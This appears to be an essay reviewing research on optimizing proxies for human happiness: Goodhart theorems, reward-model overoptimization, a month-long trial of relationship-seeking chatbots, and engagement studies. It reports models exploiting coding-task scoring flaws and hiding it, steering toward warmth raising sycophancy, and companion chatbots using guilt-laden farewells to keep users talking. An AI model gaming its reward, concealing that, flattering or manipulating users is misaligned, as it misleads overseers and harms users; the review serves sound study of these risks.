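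"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates the problem with a content recommender. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so total utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can sum to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A system that maximizes only revenue plus engagement quality would set those two to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. If the recommender starts with high diversity and well-being, total utility first rises, then levels off and falls below where it began.

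By the second theorem, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy will eventually bring utility down to any given level, however low, or below it. This holds if and only if a condition called compactness is met. Roughly, a change that goes far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the given level.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not guarantee that optimizing a proxy causes any loss. In Neth's example, a person values happiness and beauty equally, limited resources constrain both, and the proxy counts only happiness. Optimization ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Someone who began with 3 units of each ends up worse off, but someone who began with 2 of each ends up slightly better off,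 even though compactness holds in both cases. The second person avoids a net loss because beauty cannot fall below zero.

The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest value. There may well be a limit to how bad a life can be, but a proxy could still do harm within that limit.

Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that any possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both hold, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. Sleep plausibly meets this condition, since no amount of entertainment would make up for never sleeping. In practice an app cannot reduce sleep to zero, because tired users eventually put the phone down. The harm depends on how much sleep they lose before then, which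 the theorem doesn't address because it concerns only the long run. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) had already noted a concern about how far the paper's results apply to current real-world settings.

Neth also distinguishes ideal proxy loss, which compares the outcome with the best one available, from actual proxy loss, which compares it with the status quo. In the budget model with displacement, the ideal loss is 2.24 + 0.2 = 2.44, while the actual loss is only 0.2. Without displacement, the ideal loss is still 1.24, but the actual loss is −1, which is a gain. The ideal loss is the most value it would be worth giving up to be able to optimize the true goal, so a better measure can be worth some sacrifice even when the proxy does no harm.

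Both theorems cover only proxies that omit something. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) followed Neth's suggestion to study proxies that respond to every attribute, and gave a condition under which some of these are also catastrophic. They also considered a finite set of outcomes, none of them perfect by human standards, and showed that an error about a single outcome can be enough to make a proxy catastrophic. In their example, a system controls a railway junction with four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do but gives the top score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash, so it chooses the crash. This proves that a disastrous proxy can pass a strict test, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

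Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding constant the attributes that the proxy omits, or regularly updating the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. Neth replies that both remedies require measurements that weren't available, which is why a proxy was used in the first place. Using several proxies also fails if they all omit the same thing. A more modest rule is to stop optimizing when life gets worse. This requires knowing only whether life is getting better or worse, but some harm, such as damage to a friendship, may take months to become visible.

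### Heavy and light tails

How far a designer can safely optimize a proxy also depends on how its errors are distributed. A distribution has light tails if extreme values almost never occur, as with adult height, and heavy tails if enormous values occasionally occur, as with wealth.

Suppose a system scores thousands of possible evenings and keeps the few that score highest. Each score is how much the person would like the evening, plus an error. If errors have lighter tails than liking, a very high score probably reflects very high liking. If errors have heavier tails, it probably reflects a huge error, and the person may like that evening no more than an average one.

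Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of each result for errors that are independent of the goal. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the goal, stricter selection eventually brings the expected value of the chosen options back to the average of all the options. With sufficiently light-tailed errors, the expected value rises without limit as selection gets stricter, provided the goal has no upper limit.

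El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked how selective one can be before selection backfires. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before selection. With a correlation of 0.99, a system could keep as few as the top 14 percent, and keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. With the 0.91 from the touch experiment, it would have to keep the top 46 percent. The limits are far looser for normally distributed errors, which have light tails. Their formula for that case implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until the system is choosing about one option in 50 billion. How selective a system can safely be therefore depends heavily on the tails of the error distribution as well as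 on the correlation.

If a measure's errors are independent of the goal, stricter selection on the measure can undo an earlier gain, but it does not push the expected goal below its starting average. That can happen only when the errors depend on the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) constructed a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, and stricter selection drove the goal toward its minimum. When goal and error were both normally distributed and the goal varied more than the error, the expected goal kept rising despite the dependence.

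The harmful kind of dependence is easy to imagine for engagement. If people least enjoy the sessions they feel most drawn to, as in compulsive gambling, then selecting for engagement selects for low liking.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that adjusts its content according to whether users ask for more or less of something. To represent addiction, users' requests drift toward what they have already seen. The measure used to choose a recommender underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings, the measure correlated with true satisfaction at 0.8. But the setting with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, produced a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best setting produced 56,539. The simulation shows that a measure can correlate well with true satisfaction and still give its highest score to a very bad setting, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard it as compelling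 evidence about real users.

Happiness measures probably differ in how heavy-tailed their errors are. A five-star rating cannot be wrong by more than four stars, which rules out enormous errors, but once everyone gives a system five stars, the score cannot show further improvement. Time spent has a much wider range, with most sessions lasting minutes and a few lasting all night, so its errors are more likely to have heavy tails. This is a guess based on the form of the measures, and data on each would have to confirm it.

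### Overoptimization in reward models

The best measurements of a proxy failing under increasing optimization come from language models. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study of what happens when a chatbot optimizes this prediction too hard, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people because collecting human judgements at every stage would have been expensive. They trained proxy models to imitate the gold model's preferences.

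Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by how far the chatbot's behaviour had moved from its starting point, using KL divergence. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. In one example they describe, longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, so a proxy may learn to reward length itself, and the chatbot then produces longer answers that are no better. They did not expect their results to cover deliberate manipulation of the proxy, which the models of the time were too weak to attempt, and they warned against extrapolating to more capable models. Neth cites later evidence that language models exploit flaws in how coding tasks are scored and obscure that they are doing so.

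Later work has found the same rise and fall with methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, under these methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the size of the chatbot made little difference, but larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimization, but that each round helps less than the one before.

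Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of feedback to the picture. They generated up to 300,000 comparisons with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained much smaller proxies on them. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41 percent. Allowing more divergence than the data support brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization.

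Aouad and colleagues' rule looks like a way to decide when to stop optimizing. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. Both can be right, because the rule applies to a proxy that is wrong because it was trained on too few of the gold model's judgements. It does not cover a gold standard that is itself the wrong target. For happiness, the gold model corresponds to a user's rating, not to the user's liking. With unlimited data, a system could predict ratings perfectly and still learn to produce good ratings without giving the user enjoyment.

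Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two open reward models, and most of the evidence pointed to light tails. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models' errors are light-tailed too, which gives some reassurance about reward models. It gives none about happiness, because the tests covered scores for text, not measures like hours of use or heartbeat data.

A limited amount of optimization can still be useful. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends toward catastrophe. They also showed that limiting the system's capability by the right amount yields valuable results, which matches the early rise in the reward-model curves.

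### Predictions for each family of measures

The models suggest how each family of happiness measures should fail when a system optimizes it hard and has no other target:

- **Engagement and choice:** Time spent and return visits should rise faster than reported pleasure, with the widest gap among the heaviest users. If pleasure keeps pace, wanting is probably not much cheaper to raise than liking.
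- **Self-reported satisfaction and approval:** Scores should stay useful for longer than time spent because the scale limits the size of any error. When they fail, the cause should be something that sways the answer, such as flattery, attractive promises or a pleasant ending.
- **Facial expressions:** Systems should find ways to prompt smiles through politeness and social cues, so that people smile more without reporting more pleasure.
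- **Physiological and wearable signals:** These should fail early. Fear and exercise raise heart rate as readily as delight does, so optimization should increase arousal, meaning how activated the body is, without making the experience more pleasant.
- **Neural markers:** A marker that researchers chose because it predicts choices should respond to cues for a reward even when liking stays the same. One that they validated against liking should last longer, but only for experiences similar to those in the validation study.

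## Testing for the separation: a month of conversations with relationship-seeking AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looks for a separation of wanting and liking in chatbot users. British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and how hard it tried to befriend them was randomly assigned.

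*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) described an "addiction-like" pattern in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less, but the trial's results support a weaker claim.

### Setting the dose

The trial's definition of relationship-seeking included humanlike cues such as humour, displays of emotion and claims to have lived through things. It also included efforts to build a bond, such as disclosing more over time and showing interest in the user.

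Instructing a chatbot to behave this way is easy, but a user can talk it out of the role. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that changes a language model's behaviour when added to its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They had language models write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking answer and a relationship-avoiding one. Training then looked for a single vector v that made the first kind of answer more likely when added and the second more likely when subtracted. If h is the model's activation at the chosen layer, the steered activation is

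h + λv

The trial used Llama-3.1-70B and set the dose, λ, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The chatbot was cold and formal at −1, behaved as usual at 0, and was warmest at 1.

In a calibration study, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, while its coherence hardly changed. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner partway through a conversation, the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, even at doses of ±1.5, while models given only instructions shifted by about four points. The unsteered model shifted much as the instructed models did, so the main comparison is between the two positive doses and the two negative ones, leaving out zero.

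### The measures and the average results

The main study enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census on age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes a day. Participants were randomly assigned not only a dose but also a topic, either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 91 percent of those who began the conversations finished the month. A separate study gave 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later.

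The table gives the average difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. All the measures of liking and wanting except the goodbye used scales from 0 to 100.

| Component | Measure | When | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | How engaging the AI was | After each conversation | +7.4 points |
| Liking | How likeable the AI was | After each conversation | +5.4 points |
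| Wanting | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Every Friday | +6.0 points |
| Wanting | Intention to seek AI companionship in future | Start and end | +5.8 points |
| Wanting | Choosing to say goodbye | End | Not significant |
| Well-being | Emotional health | Start and end | −0.02 standard deviations, not significant |
| Well-being | Social health | Start and end | +0.05 standard deviations, not significant |

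For the goodbye, participants learned that the servers were about to shut down and chose whether to have a last conversation or finish at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning them more. The two health scores came from validated questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connectedness.

The evidence for separation is in how the scores changed over the month. These averages don't show it, because the warmer versions scored higher on both liking and wanting.

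In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the 19 further sessions, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points. More than half of the narrowing therefore came from people finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging over time. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the versions, and that comparison stayed stable all month, so the shift was specific to the chatbot's appeal.

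Sadness at parting rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions. It rose faster at higher doses, by a further 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ, though this result was only just statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.045).

Falling pleasure and growing attachment may be harmless, since long marriages lose their novelty too. Kirk and colleagues considered this and pointed to a third measure, how well people felt the AI understood them. This should grow as a friendship deepens, but it fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster at higher doses.

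The conversations also did not visibly improve participants' health on average. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on emotional health ran from −0.10 to 0.06 standard deviations, which makes a large average effect in either direction unlikely. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. Their conversations temporarily improved their mood, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

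### Why the middle dose had the strongest effect

The chatbot was most engaging at λ = 0.5, where attachment and the desire for future companionship also peaked. All three were lower at λ = 1. The calibration study makes it unlikely that they fell because the warmest version was less coherent. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that a nearly human robot can cause. On this account, people enjoy some warmth from a machine but are put off when it gushes or claims experiences it cannot have had. The explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it against others.

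A developer who tried all five versions and kept the one users rated most engaging would also have kept the one that produced the most attachment. By the trial's estimate, the median model released in 2025 was already at about λ = 0.28. Because liking and wanting peaked at the same dose, comparing the five versions at a single moment would have suggested that either could substitute for the other.

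Increasing the model's relationship-seeking (λ) also made it more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = 1.5. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report a similar side effect of training chatbots to sound warmer, which made them 40 percent more likely to validate users' false beliefs. Some of the effects the trial attributes to relationship-seeking may therefore be users' responses to being agreed with.

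### How many people wanted more and liked less

An average can hide people who move in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues fitted two trend lines for each participant. One followed liking, using the engaging and likeable ratings, and the other followed sadness at parting. The directions of the two lines put each person in one of four groups:

- 44.8 percent liked the AI more and wanted it more.
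- 19.1 percent liked it less and wanted it less.
- 12.7 percent liked it more without wanting it more.
- 23.4 percent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treated as a sign of possible dependency.

Another version of the analysis puts the last two shares at 13.8 and 23.0 percent. In both, most people showed no separation.

Across individuals, wanting and liking still tended to move together. The shares add up to 68.2 percent of participants who wanted the AI more over time and 42.5 percent who liked it less. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 29 percent would have been in the dependency group, but fewer were. Among people whose liking rose, 78 percent also wanted the AI more, compared with 55 percent of those whose liking fell.

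Comparing how common the dependency profile was among people exposed to warm and cold chatbots is a better test of whether relationship-seeking causes separation. For every 20 people exposed to the warm versions instead of the cold ones, one additional person fit the profile, or one for every 23 in the other version of the analysis. When the comparison was between a warm chatbot discussing emotional topics and a cold one discussing policy, there was one additional person for every 12 or 11, depending on the analysis.

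The difference of one in 20, or five percentage points, and the reported odds ratio of 1.32 imply that about 26 percent of people had the profile with a warm chatbot and 21 percent with a cold one. Most people in the dependency group would probably have been in it with either version. The grouping also ignores the size of the changes, so someone whose liking fell by half a point counts the same as someone who came to dread the sessions. When the researchers subtracted each person's liking trend from their wanting trend, the companionship conditions still produced larger gaps, with moderate standardized differences of 0.44 to 0.65.

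### Did the trial measure wanting?

The dependency profile was based on agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Sadness at an ending is a feeling about a loss, and people can be sad to leave a party because they enjoyed it, without any urge to go to another. The statement's meaning also changed during the study, since it referred to a weekend's break on the first three Fridays and to the end of daily access on the fourth. Most of the rise in agreement came in that last week.

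Psychologists classify distress at separation in yet another way. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies. The reviewers treat this distress as one of four functions of an attachment bond, along with wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them for comfort and relying on them as a base from which to explore. They distinguish attachment from liking, dependence and addiction, and found that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some scales of "AI dependence" contain questions about emotional attachment but no indicator of dependence.

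The distinction matters in practice. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for five weeks. Their attachment increased, but their self-reported dependence did not.

Kirk and colleagues' other measures of wanting also have weaknesses. An intention to seek AI companionship is closer to a considered wish, or to a prediction of how pleasant it would be. Choosing to say goodbye may reflect politeness or curiosity. It was common even with the coldest version of the AI, where 15.8 percent of those who said goodbye came away feeling more negative about the AI, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions. The best questionnaire item may have been whether people wished they could consult the AI between sessions, but the analysis combined it with whether they had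 acted on the AI's advice. The combined score was only 2.7 points higher for the warm versions.

Participants were also paid to come back, so their daily return doesn't measure how much they wanted to. "Engaging" is an ambiguous measure of liking, since a conversation can hold someone's attention without giving much pleasure.

### What the design leaves open

Some of the trial's claims about repeated exposure depend on comparing its two studies. After a month of conversations, 43.9 percent of people chose to say goodbye, compared with 28.0 percent after a single session. But the trial did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so something other than repeated exposure could have caused the difference. Comparisons between doses within each study do not have this problem.

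Researchers can randomize exposure to AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and the longer break reduced loneliness slightly. Researchers can also include a comparison activity, without which a habit formed with an AI companion might seem specific to AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

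The trial's main limitation as a guide to choosing a target is that it involved no optimization. The researchers fixed each chatbot's manner in advance, and users' reactions never changed it, so the trial shows what one trait does to people over a month. A system trained on engagement might have larger effects, because it could combine that trait with others, adapt it to each user and develop methods the researchers hadn't considered. Its effects might also be smaller, if training made it more useful as a way to keep people coming back.

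### A procedure for detecting separation

With some changes, a developer could use the same design to test a product:

1. **Measure each component separately.** Ask how pleasant a conversation was immediately afterwards. For wanting, use something that costs the user effort, such as optional unpaid sessions, and ask about urges to use the system between sessions. Include a direct question about dependence as well, because *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing dependence measures did not match young adults' own reports.
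2. **Vary the dose at random.** Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people at each of five doses, enough to reveal a peak in the middle that a comparison of two versions could have missed. For a system trained on users' reactions, the doses can be copies saved early, midway and late in training, which turns optimization pressure into the thing being varied. Another group should do without the system or do something else.
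3. **Repeat the measurements for weeks.** A one-day test would have found the 11-point advantage and missed its decline. Since the approaching end of a study can itself raise sadness, analyse the last week separately.
4. **Keep the well-being measures out of training.** Use them to judge the finished versions, and never to reward the system or to choose repeatedly among versions. Otherwise they become targets too, and the Goodhart effect applies to them.
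5. **Classify individual trajectories.** Estimate each person's trend in wanting and in liking, and count those who want more while liking less. Compare that share between doses and with the share expected if the two trends were unrelated. Then compare the size of the gap between the trends, because counting directions alone gives a trivial change the same weight as a serious one.

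## Engagement and choice as measures of happiness

Participants in the month-long trial came back each day because the researchers paid them, whereas most app users come back by choice. Companies commonly treat such choices as evidence of what people value.

There is a serious case for relying on choice. People usually know more about their own tastes and circumstances than a designer does. They also give up something when they choose, even if only an evening, whereas anyone can tap five stars without thinking. A popular service records huge numbers of choices without surveying anyone. And a designer who overrules people's choices has to substitute some other judgement of what is good for them.

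Some evidence supports the practice. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantially more consumer surplus than a bestseller list, though some users gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a purchase beyond what they pay. But economists normally estimate it from choices, so the higher surplus is a gain in well-being only if people choose well.

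### Two selves and one record of clicks

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can fail its users even when its owners only want to make them happy. They give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away.

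In one model, each user has two selves. The reflective self weighs the content against other uses of the time. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can consider leaving. The platform records the same clicks whichever self kept the user there.

Suppose the reflective self wants n items on average and is equally likely to have had enough after any of them. Each item it wants is worth v, and the time an item takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. After any item, the impulsive self carries on with probability p. Once the reflective self has had enough, impulse adds p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p), further items that are worth nothing to it. Therefore

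session length = n + p/(1 − p)

net utility = n(v − 1) − p/(1 − p)

The table uses made-up values, with v = 1.5 throughout.

| Content | Items wanted (n) | Impulse (p) | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Slightly compulsive | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Very compulsive | 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Better, not compulsive | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

An analyst who sees sessions grow from 10 items to 14 can't tell whether the user's net utility has risen to 7 or fallen to 1. If the platform makes the original content even more compulsive, sessions reach 15 items at p = 5/6, where the user's net utility is zero. Beyond that point, the user's reflective self expects a net loss from opening the app, so the user stays away and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why some heavy users quit abruptly.

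When p is zero, longer sessions mean happier users. Whether engagement is a safe target depends on what the platform can change. Maximizing engagement helps users if the platform's options differ mainly in how much there is worth watching, but harms them if the options differ mainly in how hard it is to stop. A designer can't tell from session lengths which case applies.

### Enrichment, temptation and an evening's viewing

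Temptation also affects what people pick. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every option two values for each user: enrichment, the benefit of consuming it, and temptation, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much enrichment counts. Ratings follow the same formula with a larger λ, on the assumption that people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

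Suppose λ is 0.4 for choices and 0.8 for ratings, and that someone who rejects the app's recommendation will scroll on their phone instead.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reality show | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Scrolling | 1 | 8 | 5.2 | 2.4 |

A system trained on choices recommends the reality show, and the user gets 3 units of enrichment. A system trained on ratings recommends the documentary, but the user finds scrolling more tempting, so they scroll instead and get only 1 unit. The best recommendation is the drama alone, which yields 6 units. If the system also offered the reality show, the user would pick it and get only 3.

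The best recommendation also depends on what the person would otherwise do. If the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, its choice score is 4.2. The person would choose any of the three programmes over revising, so the system should recommend nothing.

One of the researchers gives their own first Netflix order as an example. When the company still posted DVDs, they ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. Anwar and colleagues report that their method beat systems that ignore temptation, both in simulations and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, but neither test measured whether anyone felt better.

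Both models contrast momentary impulses with something close to a considered wish, and neither is about liking as such. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, while Anwar and colleagues leave enrichment open, so it can mean stated preferences or long-term benefit. A guest may enjoy every chip and still wish they had eaten fewer. Regret about time spent is therefore good evidence that engagement has diverged from what people want for themselves, but weaker evidence that it has diverged from pleasure.

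### When the conflict is mild

Even without temptation, engagement can fail to reflect what people value. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose the option that is best for them. A platform shows them two items at a time, each either popular or niche. Everyone moderately values popular items. A small fraction of users values niche items very highly, and the rest would rather have nothing than a niche item.

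If the fraction of users who like niche items is small enough, a platform that maximizes engagement never shows those items, because a popular one is more likely to get a click. It therefore never learns which users like them. The alternative policy shows every user one item of each type at first, then drops the niche items for users whose choices suggest they don't care for them. For a platform that gives substantial weight to the future, this policy raised average utility by 53.4 percent and lowered engagement by 0.12 percent. For a platform that gives no weight to the future, it would raise utility by 29.3 percent and lower engagement by 10.6 percent.

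This suggests that designers can sometimes do far better for users at almost no commercial cost. But the gain is so large mainly because of how the model defines niche fans. The rarer they are, the more they value niche items. If they are 1 percent of users, each values a niche item at 99 and a popular item at 1. Nearly all of the 53 percent goes to them. In the version that accounts only for the present, the formulas imply that everyone else's utility falls from about 1.86 to 1.41, because one of their two options is now something they dislike. Besbes and colleagues also simulated less extreme distributions and again found that pure engagement maximization substantially reduced utility while adding very little engagement.

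The same reassurance does not apply to temptation. A platform that stops showing niche items is missing information it could get through a little experimentation, with little loss. But if its long sessions depend on compulsion, the platform would have to give up some of that time to make its users better off.

### Experiments on feeds, phones and farewells

Experiments can test how much real engagement is compulsive. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a preregistered audit of Twitter, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm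 picked.

The researchers then considered a feed that ranks posts by users' stated preferences. It contained less angry, partisan and hostile material, but it may also have favoured posts that agree with what users already believe. The comparison is good evidence of how the ranking changes a feed's contents and how people judge those contents. It doesn't show how months of reading either feed would affect anyone's happiness, and the finding about preferences covers only political posts.

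*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) used a randomized experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users to estimate how much less people would use social media if they had perfect self-control. Some were offered money to cut down for three weeks, and they continued to use social media less after the payments stopped, which points to habit. Others received an optional tool for limiting their own future screen time. People who expected to choose well later would have had no reason to use it, yet it reduced use by about 16 percent.

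They fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. This supports both the case for choice as a measure and the case against it, because more than two thirds of use would remain without those problems. But the figure is an average over existing use, while an optimizer tries to increase use. If people already spend most of the time they would endorse spending on social media, self-control problems could account for much more than 31 percent of any additional hour.

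Companion apps provide the clearest example of a loophole. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 times users said goodbye to a chatbot on one of six popular apps. In more than a third, the chatbot replied with an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then tested such replies on a total of 3,300 American adults in experiments with controlled chats.

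Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger accounted for the extra conversation, while enjoyment did not. The same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, an effect that a company would miss if it measured only conversation length. The increase in engagement is a causal result because the researchers assigned the farewells at random. The explanation for it is less certain because they measured curiosity, anger and enjoyment but did not vary them experimentally. People also presumably send few messages after an ordinary goodbye, so even a small increase could produce a large multiple.

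Companion apps may still give pleasure or comfort. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2026 paper by De Freitas and other colleagues, reports one such benefit. But a chatbot may be good company for twenty minutes and then use guilt to keep the user for one more, and a measure of time spent counts all twenty-one minutes equally.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also remove a service and observe what changes. In their deactivation study, Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension to block AI assistants for the 625 ChatGPT users and checked the users' accounts for messages sent from other devices. About 84 percent of participants said productivity was their most frequent use, which means few were looking for a companion.

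The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day break did. People who took the longer break also interacted with others in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state, broader psychological well-being or time spent working. Two weeks after the break, loneliness was still lower, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey.

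This resembles the displacement in the budget model. Asking ChatGPT for a recipe may be useful and pleasant, but it replaces a call to a parent, and no engagement measure records the missing call. Even so, time spent was not a good measure of the harm. The break reduced loneliness more among people who had held an account for longer, but the reduction did not depend on how long they had been using AI each day.

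The study has several limitations. Participants knew which group they were in. About 86 percent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes the people who valued it most. For those who took part, that choice reflects how much they valued access to AI, but it probably didn't account for the company they would gain by giving it up.

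### Heavy and light users compared

Surveys of people who already use AI cover longer periods and more ordinary behaviour, but they cannot show causes. A link between chatbot use and loneliness, for example, could arise because chatbots make people lonely or because lonely people turn to chatbots.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. More intensive use went with higher well-being overall, so a designer who looked only at total use would have found the correlation reassuring. But people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, which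 fits the idea that some of these users were unhappy beforehand.

The link looked different over a longer period. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. After accounting for initial well-being and later use, they found no direct link between how intensively people used the chatbots at the start and their well-being at the end. People whose engagement remained high had lower well-being, which was mainly linked to spending less time with others in person. These indirect associations were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. A single survey measured later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being, so the order of events is uncertain. For example, someone who loses touch with friends may become unhappy and talk to a chatbot more.

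Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examined how use of the company's Claude models relates to well-being. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to usage records. Minutes, active days and number of conversations on Claude's main chat service had almost no relationship with any of four measures of well-being. People who used AI more deliberately and less from habit tended to score higher on all four, with correlations of 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for feeling capable and 0.17 for satisfaction with life.

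These associations are modest. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3 percent of the differences in life satisfaction, and one of 0.36 for about 13 percent of the differences in self-knowledge. The comparison also favours deliberate use because people reported both their intentions and their well-being in a survey, so anyone inclined to describe themselves favourably would score well on both, whereas the amount of use came from logs. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using established scales, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. It acknowledges that the study can't show what causes what.

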